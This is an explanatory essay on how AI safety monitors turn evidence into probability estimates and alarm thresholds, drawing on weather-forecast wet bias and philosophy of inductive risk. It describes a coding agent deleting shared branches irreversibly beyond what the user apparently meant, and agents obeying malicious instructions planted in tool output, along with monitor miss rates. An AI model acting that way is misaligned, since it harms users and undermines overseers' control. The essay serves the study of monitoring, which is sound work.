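# Keeping probability estimates separate from alarm thresholds in AI monitoring systems

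## What a monitor estimates and what an alarm decides

An AI monitor is a system that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states for signs of harm. Companies use monitors on chatbots, for example to catch people seeking help with a cyberattack, and on agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands themselves. Each monitor has an operator, the company or person who decides what happens when something looks wrong. The operator needs an estimate, based on evidence, of how likely it is that something is wrong. The operator must also decide how high that probability has to be before acting, which depends on how much harm mistakes would do.

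### One session, from evidence to action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts several cases from an internal incident log. In one, a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches some of them and issues a command to delete those. The deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

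Suppose a monitor reads this session before the command runs. Its evidence is the request and the command, from which it computes a *score*, the raw number that a monitor outputs. Say the score is 0.71. A score can be a probability, but this one is not. In the operator's records, 6 in 100 past commands that scored about 0.71 did damage. That gives a *probability estimate* of 0.06, a number from 0 to 1 stating how likely an event is, given only the evidence. The operator acts, by blocking, reviewing or reporting, when the estimate is at or above the *alarm threshold*. On the same evidence, the operator's system blocks the deletion if the threshold is 0.05 and lets the command delete the branches if it is 0.5.

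Anthropic's real monitor outputs none of these intermediate numbers. It is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Its first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". A second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags, using the same input but with an instruction to reason carefully. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage changed these rates to 0.4% and 17%. Part of the change presumably comes from better reasoning and part from requiring a command to fail two checks before the system blocks it, but the two effects can't be separated using only yes-or-no answers.

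Other monitors do output numbers. A *guard model* is a classifier, usually a language model, that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe. A *probe* is a far smaller classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe needs little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue its reply when the probe's score passes a threshold. A *language-model monitor* is a general-purpose model prompted to judge a request or a session. It handles unfamiliar inputs better than a probe, but it can double the cost of running the model it monitors. Human safety evaluators do similar work by hand when they read flagged sessions, or test a model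 before its release, and report how dangerous the session or model looks.

### Calibration and discrimination

A monitor's probability estimates can be good in two ways. They have good *calibration* if they match observed frequencies, so that a fifth of the events given a 20% probability occur. They have good *discrimination* if they rank harmful cases above harmless ones.

A monitor can be well calibrated without ranking sessions correctly, or rank them correctly without being well calibrated. Suppose three of ten sessions are harmful. Monitor A outputs 0.3 for every session, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the harmful sessions from the harmless ones. Monitor B outputs 0.02 for each harmful session and 0.01 for each harmless one. It ranks the sessions perfectly but is badly calibrated, since every session it scored at 2% was harmful.

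The common summary of discrimination is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Monitor B has an AUROC of 1, the maximum, and monitor A has 0.5, which is no better than chance.

AUROC is calculated without a threshold, so a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a probe to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent went on to obey. The comparison calls for some caution, because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts and the alarms over sets of ten attempts at the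 same task. The 38 tasks also fall short of the 40 that Gao had set in advance as the minimum for a firm result.

Language models can resemble monitor B. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, gave several models written medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. The models had AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.99, but most gave poorly calibrated probabilities.

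Such a model can still be useful despite its poor calibration. An operator with enough labelled cases can see that 0.015 separates monitor B's harmful sessions from the harmless ones, and put the cut-off there. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommended this sort of repair for a family of classifiers that rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. However, the cut-off of 0.015 doesn't measure how likely harm is, and the operator has to find a new one whenever the relation between scores and outcomes shifts.

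### Grading an estimate

Someone who wants honest probabilities must grade them in a way that rewards only honesty. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worked on this problem for rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that existing grading schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected.

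The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all cases. Lower is better. (Brier's original also added the squared error on the event's not happening, so it runs from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes-or-no events runs from 0 to 1.)

Say the honest estimate is p and the monitor reports q. The expected score is

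p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p. If a monitor's honest estimate is 0.06 but it reports 0.5 to be safe, its expected score worsens by 0.44², or about 0.19. A *strictly proper scoring rule* is a grading method in which only the honest estimate gets the best expected score.

Monitor A's Brier score is 0.21. Monitor B's is 0.29, which is worse, despite its perfect ranking. Brier's own example has the same structure as monitor A's, with ten forecasts and rain on three occasions. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because the forecaster had some skill at telling wet periods from dry ones.

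The score doesn't account for the harm a miss causes. Reporting a probability 0.1 too high worsens the expected score by the same amount as reporting it 0.1 too low, even if the first error leads to a nuisance and the second to a disaster.

### Where the threshold comes from

The costs come in when the operator has to act. Acting on a harmless case is a *false alarm*. Failing to act on a harmful one is a *miss*. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss cost w units, so that w is the *cost ratio*. If the probability of harm is p, acting has an expected cost of 1 − p, and holding back has an expected cost of pw. Acting is at least as cheap when

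pw ≥ 1 − p, which is the same as p ≥ 1/(1 + w).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) write the same rule as the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. They apply it to a student who may drop out of college. Needless academic support has a loss of 100 and a missed dropout has a loss of 1,000, so the college should step in once the probability of dropout reaches about 0.091.

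It can therefore be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The cost of missing a fraud grows with the size of the payment, so the threshold changes from case to case. The threshold should also vary for an agent's commands, since deleting a production database can do more harm than deleting a scratch file.

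Many thresholds in use come with no stated weighting of missed hazards against needless alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) scores the actions of coding agents against 23 rules describing hazards, and counts an action as stopped when any score reaches 0.5. If those scores are probabilities, that threshold treats a missed hazard and a needless interruption as equally bad. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each guard model's threshold at the score that flags 1% of a pool of 10,000 harmless prompts. This limits false alarms but doesn't weigh them against missed hazards. On prompts from a second collection of ordinary chats, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%.

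An alarm applies some value of w even when nobody states it. An earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, found that it identified only 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital needlessly. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this to an unstated preference against needless referrals, because GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked the same patients well. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. The preference doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because a threshold on GPT-5-mini's estimates would have caught more emergencies than the service did at the same false-alarm rate.

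### When harm is rare

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful. It is tiny for most monitors, which makes alarms look worse than they are.

Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless sessions. Of the 1,089 flagged sessions, 90 are harmful, so the probability that a flagged session is harmful is about 0.083, and about eleven in twelve alarms are false.

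With w at 20, the operator should still act on the flags, because the probability that a flag is correct, 0.083, is above the alarm threshold of 0.048. Ignoring all the flags would mean 90 misses at 20 units of loss each, or 1,800 units, while acting on all of them would mean a loss of 999. A flag can therefore be worth an alarm even when it is probably wrong. An operator who assumes that every alarm means probable harm may scrap a useful monitor because most of its flags are wrong, or treat a flagged user as guilty when the odds are eleven to one against it.

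Laboratory tests tend to hide this. On a test set where half the examples are harmful, the same monitor's flags would be right 99% of the time. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text moderation service, recalculates the share of correct flags for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a case closer to real use, in which a language model screened mental-health conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians confirmed 6 of its 11 flags. The paper defends the five false alarms as a consequence of a deliberately cautious setting, which is reasonable when a clinician reads every flag before anything else happens.

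Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. Because harmful sessions are rare, this need not mean that they consider one false alarm worse than one miss. If there are 999 harmless sessions for every harmful one, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (w = 20), the false-alarm rate should weigh about 50 times as much as the miss rate, because it applies to 999 times as many sessions.

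The arithmetic may be wrong, though, to count every false alarm as 1 unit. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the detector catches all 20, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means that only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore them all. If so, the thousandth false alarm does more harm than the first, because it leaves the officer less likely to respond to the next real one.

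Something similar happens when people approve an agent's commands one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, against 89% for the automatic classifier. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, and might have taken more care if they had been. Still, the decline over the session is what Axelsson's worry would predict, so an operator should work out w at the volume of alarms that reviewers will face.

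The severity of a miss enters the threshold formula once, through w. The estimate of 0.083 came from counting sessions, so it would be the same whether a miss were harmless or catastrophic. But severity can also distort the estimate, as it did when the Weather Channel overstated small chances of rain. Suppose a developer has penalised a monitor so heavily for misses that it reports three times the calibrated probability. It reports 0.06 for a session that should get 0.02, and an operator who set the threshold at 0.048 blocks the session. The operator chose that threshold believing that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but is in effect blocking sessions at a calibrated estimate of 0.016, as though a miss were 62 times as bad.

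In their work on coherent decision-making, Yamin and colleagues use the term *belief distortion* for a change in a stated probability when the stakes change but the evidence does not. They look for it by asking a model for a probability from the evidence alone, then asking again with the costs in view. For any monitor, human or machine, we can ask whether the cost of a miss affects only the threshold or also the estimate. An outsider cannot tell if the monitor answers only yes or no and has been told to lean towards blocking.

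## Wet bias in weather forecasts and the arithmetic of unequal blame

Rain forecasters publish their probabilities, and anyone with a rain gauge can check them a day or so later, so weather is a good place to see whether the consequences of a miss have influenced an estimate. *Wet bias* is a forecaster's tendency to overstate the chance of rain, as measured by how often it then rains. The best-known case is the Weather Channel, an American cable network and website. The statistician Nate Silver made it famous in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) and attributed it to unequal blame, because viewers resent an unexpected soaking far more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need. There is good evidence that the Weather Channel overstated small chances of rain, but weaker evidence that it did so out of fear of blame.

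### The Weather Channel's record

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of the company's forecasts with the weather that followed. Late each morning for 14 months from November 2004, they copied from the company's website the chance of precipitation (rain or snow) for that day and each of the next nine. They started with one city in every US state and dropped eight that were too far from a weather station, leaving 42. Each forecast covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and a day counted as wet if the station recorded at least a hundredth of an inch of precipitation in that time.

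The Weather Channel's clearest error was at low probabilities. It gave a same-day forecast of a 20% chance of rain on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them. If the true chance had been 20% each time, the share of wet days would almost certainly have been between 18.5% and 21.5%. Forecasts of 30% were also miscalibrated and no more useful than the average frequency of rain. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, and Bickel and Kim concluded that readers could take them at face value.

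The average same-day forecast probability of rain was 0.232 and the observed frequency was 0.180, a mean excess of 0.052. The excess was 0.086 from April to September, compared with 0.029 the rest of the year. It rained slightly less often in the warm months, but the forecasts were higher.

Two details of the method affect these averages in opposite directions. For same-day forecasts, Bickel and Kim ignored any rain that fell before they collected the forecast, which left only eight of the twelve hours in the eastern time zone. If some of these forecasts still described all twelve hours, this exaggerates the excess. The next-day forecasts, which they checked against all twelve hours, had a smaller mean excess of 0.034. But the Weather Channel used the highest hourly probability as its figure for the whole twelve hours. The chance of rain at some point in the day is usually higher than in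 the wettest hour, so unbiased hourly figures would have made the daily forecasts too low.

### Later forecasts and other forecasters

In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim repeated the exercise with almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations, made between November 2008 and October 2010. They added the National Weather Service, the government agency whose data most American forecasts start from, and CustomWeather, which supplies forecasts to other businesses. They left out same-day forecasts. The table compares their results with those of the earlier study. A positive number means the average forecast was too high.

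| Forecasts | October–March | April–September |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, same day, 2004–06 | 0.029 | 0.086 |
| Weather Channel, next day, 2004–06 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Weather Channel, next day, 2008–10 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| Weather Channel, three days ahead, 2008–10 | −0.020 | −0.026 |
| National Weather Service, next day, 2008–10 | −0.017 | −0.030 |
| National Weather Service, three days ahead, 2008–10 | −0.050 | −0.060 |
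| CustomWeather, next day, 2008–10 | −0.030 | −0.064 |

The Weather Channel's next-day overestimate of the chance of rain had almost disappeared in the warm season but had more than doubled in the cool season. From three to seven days ahead, its forecasts of the chance of rain were too low on average. These averages can hide errors that cancel out. For example, when the Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 84% of the time.

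Bickel and Floehr (2010), in *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, drew on four years of data and almost 16 million forecasts. They found that the Weather Channel's same-day forecasts below 30% were still too high, while those of 30% or more were relatively well calibrated.

The National Weather Service's forecasts were too low, which may be partly due to how its website displayed them. The site showed no figure for a 0% chance of rain and usually none for 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every missing figure as 0%. Silver had called the agency's forecasts "admirably well calibrated", but most of its probabilities failed Bickel and colleagues' calibration test. Both judgements are defensible because the test, with about a quarter of a million forecasts for each season and lead time, can detect errors of a few percentage points, which would hardly matter to someone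 planning a picnic.

The evidence on local television is thinner, and much of it comes from Kansas City. The World's *Bad weather* (2013) reports that a fifth-grader there, Stefanie Eggleston, and her father recorded every local network's 10 p.m. newscast for seven months and noted the forecasts. Silver used their data. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016), his figures show that when the forecast was a 100% chance of rain, it rained 98% of the time for the National Weather Service, 92% for the Weather Channel and only 68% for the local stations. Olson (2014), in *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services*, describes Silver's chart of the same three sources and notes that the local forecasters consistently overstated the chance of rain.

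Another summary of the Kansas City data also suggests a wet bias. McGinnis, in *Freakonomics NY Times column evaluates forecasting performace of Kansas City TV stations*, quotes a newspaper column that treated the forecasts as yes-or-no calls. The stations were right about 85% of the time one day ahead and about 73% of the time seven days ahead. Always predicting a dry day would have been right 86.3% of the time. Forecasters guessing at random would have to predict rain on about 18% of days to be right only 73% of the time, and forecasters with some skill would have to predict it even more often. Since it rained on fewer than 14% of days, the stations were probably predicting rain too often, at least a week ahead.

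*Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), however, reports the opposite bias in Oklahoma City. The study followed two media outlets that gave numerical chances of rain up to a week ahead, on 321 days in 1994 and 1995. Both predicted too little rain, and the shortfall grew with the length of the forecast. It rained after about 12% of their 0% forecasts. The study could not grade the other outlets' rain forecasts because they used things like a picture of a cloud or the phrase "kind of crummy". Opposite results from two cities don't support a general claim about local television.

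The newest figures come from *Met Office vs BBC Weather* (2025), in which University of Reading meteorologists compared two popular apps with observations from the university's weather station in autumn and winter 2024. The apps predicted rain in 17% of hours, and it rained in just under 10%. The researchers call the results preliminary and note that their gauge may miss very light rain that a person would notice. One of the apps belongs to the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, so the bias, if it is real, is not confined to commercial forecasters.

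The apparent wet bias in weather apps may not be real. Rhodes, in *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, reports later figures from the same project, 17% and 12%, but describes the 17% as the share of the time when the apps rated rain more likely than not. That share can exceed the frequency of rain even if every forecast is perfectly calibrated. If an app correctly gives a 60% chance of rain in 17% of hours and a 2% chance in the rest, it will rain in about 12% of hours. Rhodes also describes a two-week test in which the Weather Channel came first among five apps, but that test scored weather symbols and temperatures, not probabilities. Neither the project's figures nor the test results establish whether the Weather Channel still overstates small chances of rain.

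### Rounding, doubt and ordinary error

A forecast can be too high for reasons unrelated to blame, the simplest of which is rounding. The Weather Channel gave its probabilities in tenths, but rounding to the nearest tenth moves a number by at most five percentage points, so it can't turn 5.5% into 20%. Rounding can also make forecasts too low. Bickel and colleagues found that adding five percentage points to the National Weather Service's next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would improve them, as if 40% meant anything from 40% to 50%.

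The Weather Channel also tended to avoid forecasts of 50%. Bickel and colleagues report that the company thought users would take 50% as a sign that it didn't know. *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy* (Cook, 2012) summarises Silver's account, in which commercial forecasters flip a coin and report 40% or 60% instead. The counts in Bickel and Kim's data don't look like the results of a fair coin. Among forecasts made eight days ahead, 95 were for 50%, 1,255 for 40% and 4,082 for 60%. Same-day forecasts showed no avoidance, since 50% was more common than either 40% or 60%.

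Honest caution can be hard to tell apart from bias. A reader of Cook's post noted that a weather model may itself be wrong. If a model gives an event almost no chance, most of the real risk may come from the possibility that the model has failed, and a forecaster who allows for this should report a higher number. This argument is sound, because the forecaster is responding to evidence about the model and not to how bad it is to get wet. But it can't justify the Weather Channel's numbers. A forecaster who ignored the model and relied on the average frequency of rain would have said 18% for the same day, so only complete distrust of the model would bring the forecast to about 20%. Such distrust was misplaced on the days in question, since it rained on only 5.5% of them. Caution of this kind should improve calibration. If a long record shows that it has made calibration worse, the forecaster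 was too cautious, whatever the motive. This check isn't possible for events too rare to leave a long record.

Ordinary miscalibration comes from flaws in models or procedures. The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight days ahead had a mean excess of 0.052, the same as its same-day forecasts. But human forecasters rarely adjusted forecasts more than six days ahead, so the eight-day numbers came almost directly from the company's computers. The likely cause of the excess is the oddly frequent forecast of 60%, which made up about a quarter of the eight-day forecasts. Hardly any evidence available that far ahead could justify a chance that high.

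An average excess is therefore not enough to identify a motive, and none of these weather studies tested for belief distortion by varying the stakes alone. The seasonal difference in Bickel and Kim's data comes closest to such a test. People presumably mind rain more in summer, when they have more plans outdoors, and the excess was larger then. But the evidence available to forecasters also changes with the seasons. Measured by improvement over always forecasting the average frequency of rain, the Weather Channel's same-day forecasts were about half as good in the warm months as in the cool ones. By 2008–10, the seasonal difference in next-day forecasts had also reversed, although people presumably still minded rain more in summer.

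### Blame or software

The direct evidence for the blame account is an interview by Silver. In a passage of his book that a reader transcribed at Econlib (2014), Silver calls the exaggeration of small chances deliberate and says the Weather Channel was willing to admit it. Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the company, told him, "if it has zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble". This is good evidence of how at least one insider saw the company's incentives, but it doesn't show how, or how much, those incentives changed the forecasts.

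Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause, the software that The Weather Channel's forecasters used. Forecasters edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and an algorithm then made the smallest change to the underlying probabilities that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software apparently treated all probabilities in that range as nearly equivalent.

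Suppose the computer guidance gives a 45% chance of rain, but a forecaster thinks the chance is only 5% and changes the description to a dry one. The smallest change consistent with that description would lower the probability to 29%. The published figure would then be far above the forecaster's own estimate, even though nobody meant to exaggerate.

This explanation fits the location of the error, which was almost entirely below the cut-off for a dry forecast. It may also explain why the Weather Channel gave a same-day chance of 10% only 2,469 times, compared with 4,316 times for 0% and 4,930 for 20%. Still, Bickel and Kim offer it only as a possibility, and it is not obvious why the excess forecasts were at 20% when the smallest change would leave them nearer 30%.

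Both explanations come from Rose. In the conference version of their paper, Bickel and Kim (2008) credit the account of the software to correspondence with him in December 2007. The two explanations are compatible, since the software could have created the excess while fear of complaints gave the company little reason to remove it. The software explains the pattern better, although the interview is stronger evidence that the company was content with it. Comparing the original computer guidance with the edited forecasts would help to separate the two explanations, as would a record of how the numbers changed when the company altered its software.

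It is also uncertain how unequal the blame is. *That's not what my app says* reports a survey in which most participants did not count a rain forecast as wrong if they stayed dry but it rained nearby, which suggests some tolerance of false alarms. But Rhodes mentions that Chester Zoo and other British tourist attractions have complained that a single rain-cloud symbol for a mostly dry day could put visitors off. A reader's comment at Graph Paper Diaries recalls that newspapers in the American Northwest once criticised forecasters after schools closed for snow that never came, and that the forecasters soon afterwards failed to predict storms that left office workers sleeping at their desks. When false alarms attract most of the blame, a forecaster has a reason to report too low a probability.

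### The best report under unequal blame

The blame account can be made precise enough to test. Suppose viewers grade a forecaster by squared error, as in the Brier score, but multiply the penalty by w whenever it rains. Here the cost ratio w belongs to the audience, and measures how much more they resent a miss than a false alarm. If the honest chance of rain is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected penalty is

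wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Raising q a little reduces the first term at a rate of 2wp(1 − q) and increases the second at a rate of 2(1 − p)q. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

A logarithmic penalty has the same solution. The penalty is −ln q when it rains and −ln(1 − q) when it stays dry. If viewers multiply the first penalty by w, the expected penalty is smallest when wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and solving for q gives the formula above.

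The result is simpler in terms of *odds*, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Rearranging the formula gives

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p).

The forecaster does best by multiplying the honest odds by w and reporting the resulting probability. If w is 1, that probability is p, as under the ordinary Brier score. Developers can produce the same shift in an AI monitor, sometimes without intending to, by giving harmful examples extra weight in training.

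An honest forecast of 5.5% corresponds to odds of about 0.058, and a reported 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, which is about 4.3 times as high. This model would therefore produce The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts if viewers minded a miss about 4.3 times as much as a false alarm.

But one constant weight cannot explain the data, because the same w should also affect every other forecast. It would turn an honest 60% into 87%. A reported 60% would stand for an honest 26%, so rain should have followed only about a quarter of the Weather Channel's 60% forecasts. Its 602 same-day forecasts of 60% passed Bickel and Kim's calibration test, which means that it rained after roughly 55% to 65% of them. With w at 4.3, the gap between the honest chance and the report should be widest when the honest chance is about 33%, which becomes 67%, but reports in that part of the range were well calibrated.

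The blame account can fit the errors if w varies with the forecast. Viewers who hear 60% take an umbrella and have nothing to complain about if it rains, while those who hear 5% leave it at home and get wet. Forecasters would then have a strong reason to raise their lowest numbers to about 20% and little reason to change the rest. This is plausible, but a weight that can take any value at any point in the range would fit almost any pattern of errors. The good fit is therefore no reason to prefer blame as an explanation over the editing software, which would also have distorted only the low forecasts.

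The best report also depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose viewers' anger is proportional to the error and not to its square. The expected penalty becomes wp(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is a straight line in q, so the best report is always either 0% or 100%. The forecaster should switch to 100% once p reaches 1/(1 + w), which is also the alarm threshold when a miss is w times as bad as a false alarm. The reported percentage would then be an alarm, because it would show only whether p had reached that threshold.

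The Kansas City forecasts may be closer to this case. A shift in odds never turns an uncertain forecast into a certain one. Even if the stations rounded 95% up to 100%, raising an honest forecast of 68% to 95% would take a w of about 9. It seems more likely that some forecasters said "100%" when they meant that people should expect rain, although this can't be confirmed from the published summaries.

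### Counting the same cost twice

A forecaster who inflates a report to avoid blame has already allowed for a miss being worse than a false alarm. If a miss is treated as w times as bad, the report under the squared or logarithmic penalty reaches 50% exactly when the honest chance of rain reaches 1/(1 + w). A viewer who gives misses the same extra weight as the forecaster will therefore make the right decision every time by carrying an umbrella whenever the forecast is 50% or more. A viewer who also lowers the threshold applies that extra weight twice and carries the umbrella too often.

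Suppose the organiser of a garden party can hire a tent. If the day stays dry, hiring the tent wastes $100. If it rains and there is no tent, the organiser ends up $430 worse off than with one. The second loss is 4.3 times the first, so the organiser should hire the tent when the chance of rain is at least 1/5.3, or about 19%. With an honest forecast of 5.5%, the organiser would do without. But the forecaster reports 20%, so the organiser hires the tent. Over a hundred such days, the organiser would waste about $9,450 on tents to avoid about $2,365 of losses.

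The general result follows from the odds. The organiser hires the tent when the reported odds are at least 1/w. Because the reported odds are w times the honest ones, this happens when the honest odds are at least 1/w², which is the same as

p ≥ 1/(1 + w²).

With w at 4.3, w² is about 18.5, and the threshold on the honest chance falls from 19% to about 5%. The organiser set the threshold for a ratio of 4.3 but acts as though rain without a tent were 18.5 times as bad as a wasted tent.

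The forecaster and the user may have different cost ratios. If the forecaster multiplies the odds by w and the user's own ratio is v, the user in effect acts on a ratio of wv. Similarly, the inflated estimates of the overcautious monitor described earlier turned an intended ratio of 20 into about 62. The ratio grows with each further stage of inflation. If a forecasting company multiplies the odds by 4.3, a television station multiplies them by 4.3 again, and the viewer sets a threshold for a ratio of 4.3, the combined ratio is nearly 80. Silver observed that wet bias grew with distance from the government's original data. Repeated inflation would produce that pattern, but so could unrelated errors at each stage.

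### When a reader can undo the inflation

If w is known and constant, a reader can recover the honest estimate by dividing the reported odds by w:

p = q/(q + w(1 − q)).

Dividing the odds by w = 4.3 turns a reported 20% back into 5.5%, so the inflation loses no information in this case. Multiplying all the odds by the same number keeps the forecasts in the same order, so discrimination is unchanged and only calibration gets worse.

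Forecasters don't publish a value for w, though, and may not have a particular one in mind. A cyclist who commented on Cook's post ignores any forecast chance of rain up to 60%. If every forecast had its odds multiplied by 4.3, this would be a sensible rule, because the true chance of rain would be at most 26% whenever the cyclist ignored the forecast. With the Weather Channel's same-day forecasts, the same rule would mean setting out even when the true chance of rain was 60%.

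A reader with enough past forecasts can look up how often it rained after each forecast probability instead of using w. Bickel and colleagues offer their results for this purpose, but doubt that many users would know how to correct a forecast without them. A table of past frequencies can also correct errors that dividing the odds by w cannot. If a Kansas City station forecast a 100% chance of rain, dividing the odds by any w would still give 100%, while the table would give about 68%.

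Such a table only works while the forecaster's habits stay the same. In the warm months of 2004–06, the Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were too high by 0.064 on average. Subtracting that amount from its warm-season forecasts in 2008–10, when the average excess was 0.006, would have made them too low by 0.058.

If software or rounding turns estimates of both 3% and 15% into a reported 20% chance of rain, readers can't recover the original estimate from a table of past forecasts and outcomes. They can learn only the average chance of rain across the two groups. An organiser who would hire a tent at 10% needs to know whether the estimate was 3% or 15%.

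Viewers' corrections may also change what forecasters do. Olson quotes Silver's remark that television forecasters don't bother with accuracy because they expect the public not to believe them. If viewers start to discount a reported 20%, a forecaster who still wants them to carry umbrellas has a reason to report 30%. A correction based on the old forecasts will then be too small.

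## Whether a probability estimate can be free of value judgments

A forecaster who reports a 5% chance of rain as 20%, so that viewers will carry umbrellas, has let a judgment about how bad it is to get wet change the estimate. The forecaster could instead report 5% and leave that judgment to viewers, but some philosophers of science doubt that anyone can keep such judgments out of an estimate entirely. They argue that every scientific conclusion, perhaps even a bare probability, depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. If they are right, nobody can build a monitor whose estimates depend only on the evidence.

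### Rudner's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Philosophers now call it the argument from *inductive risk*, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. It has five steps:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. No evidence completely proves a hypothesis.
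3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner thought the point applied throughout science. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

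Earlier writers had pointed out that scientists' values influence which problems they study. Rudner considered this a weak argument, because an opponent can reply that scientists choose a problem before the science starts. That reply is harder to make about judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

Most of the argument holds for the monitor that reads the branch-deletion session. The evidence is inconclusive because the request doesn't specify which branches the programmer meant. Step 4 is the threshold formula in words.

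Step 1 is true of only some monitors. When a guard model labels a prompt "unsafe", the label in effect amounts to accepting a hypothesis, and someone has decided, knowingly or not, how much suspicion is enough for it. When a monitor outputs a probability of 0.06 that a command will do damage, that doesn't amount to accepting either that it will or that it won't.

### Reporting probabilities instead

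Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses has to make value judgments, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't specify who will receive it. A doctor may want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys, and the same probability of safety could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. If the laboratory only accepts or rejects the batch, it will give one of them the wrong answer. Always applying the strictest standard would deny the vet a vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the laboratory reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high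 enough. The same applies when a monitor has two customers, one that sends suspicious sessions to a reviewer and one that suspends the user's account. Each needs its own threshold, which it can apply to an estimate of 0.06 but not to an "unsafe" label.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p. That hypothesis could also be false, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be.

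Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives a hypothesis its probability, and it looked nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He wrote that these problems might defeat his own view but could not save Rudner's.

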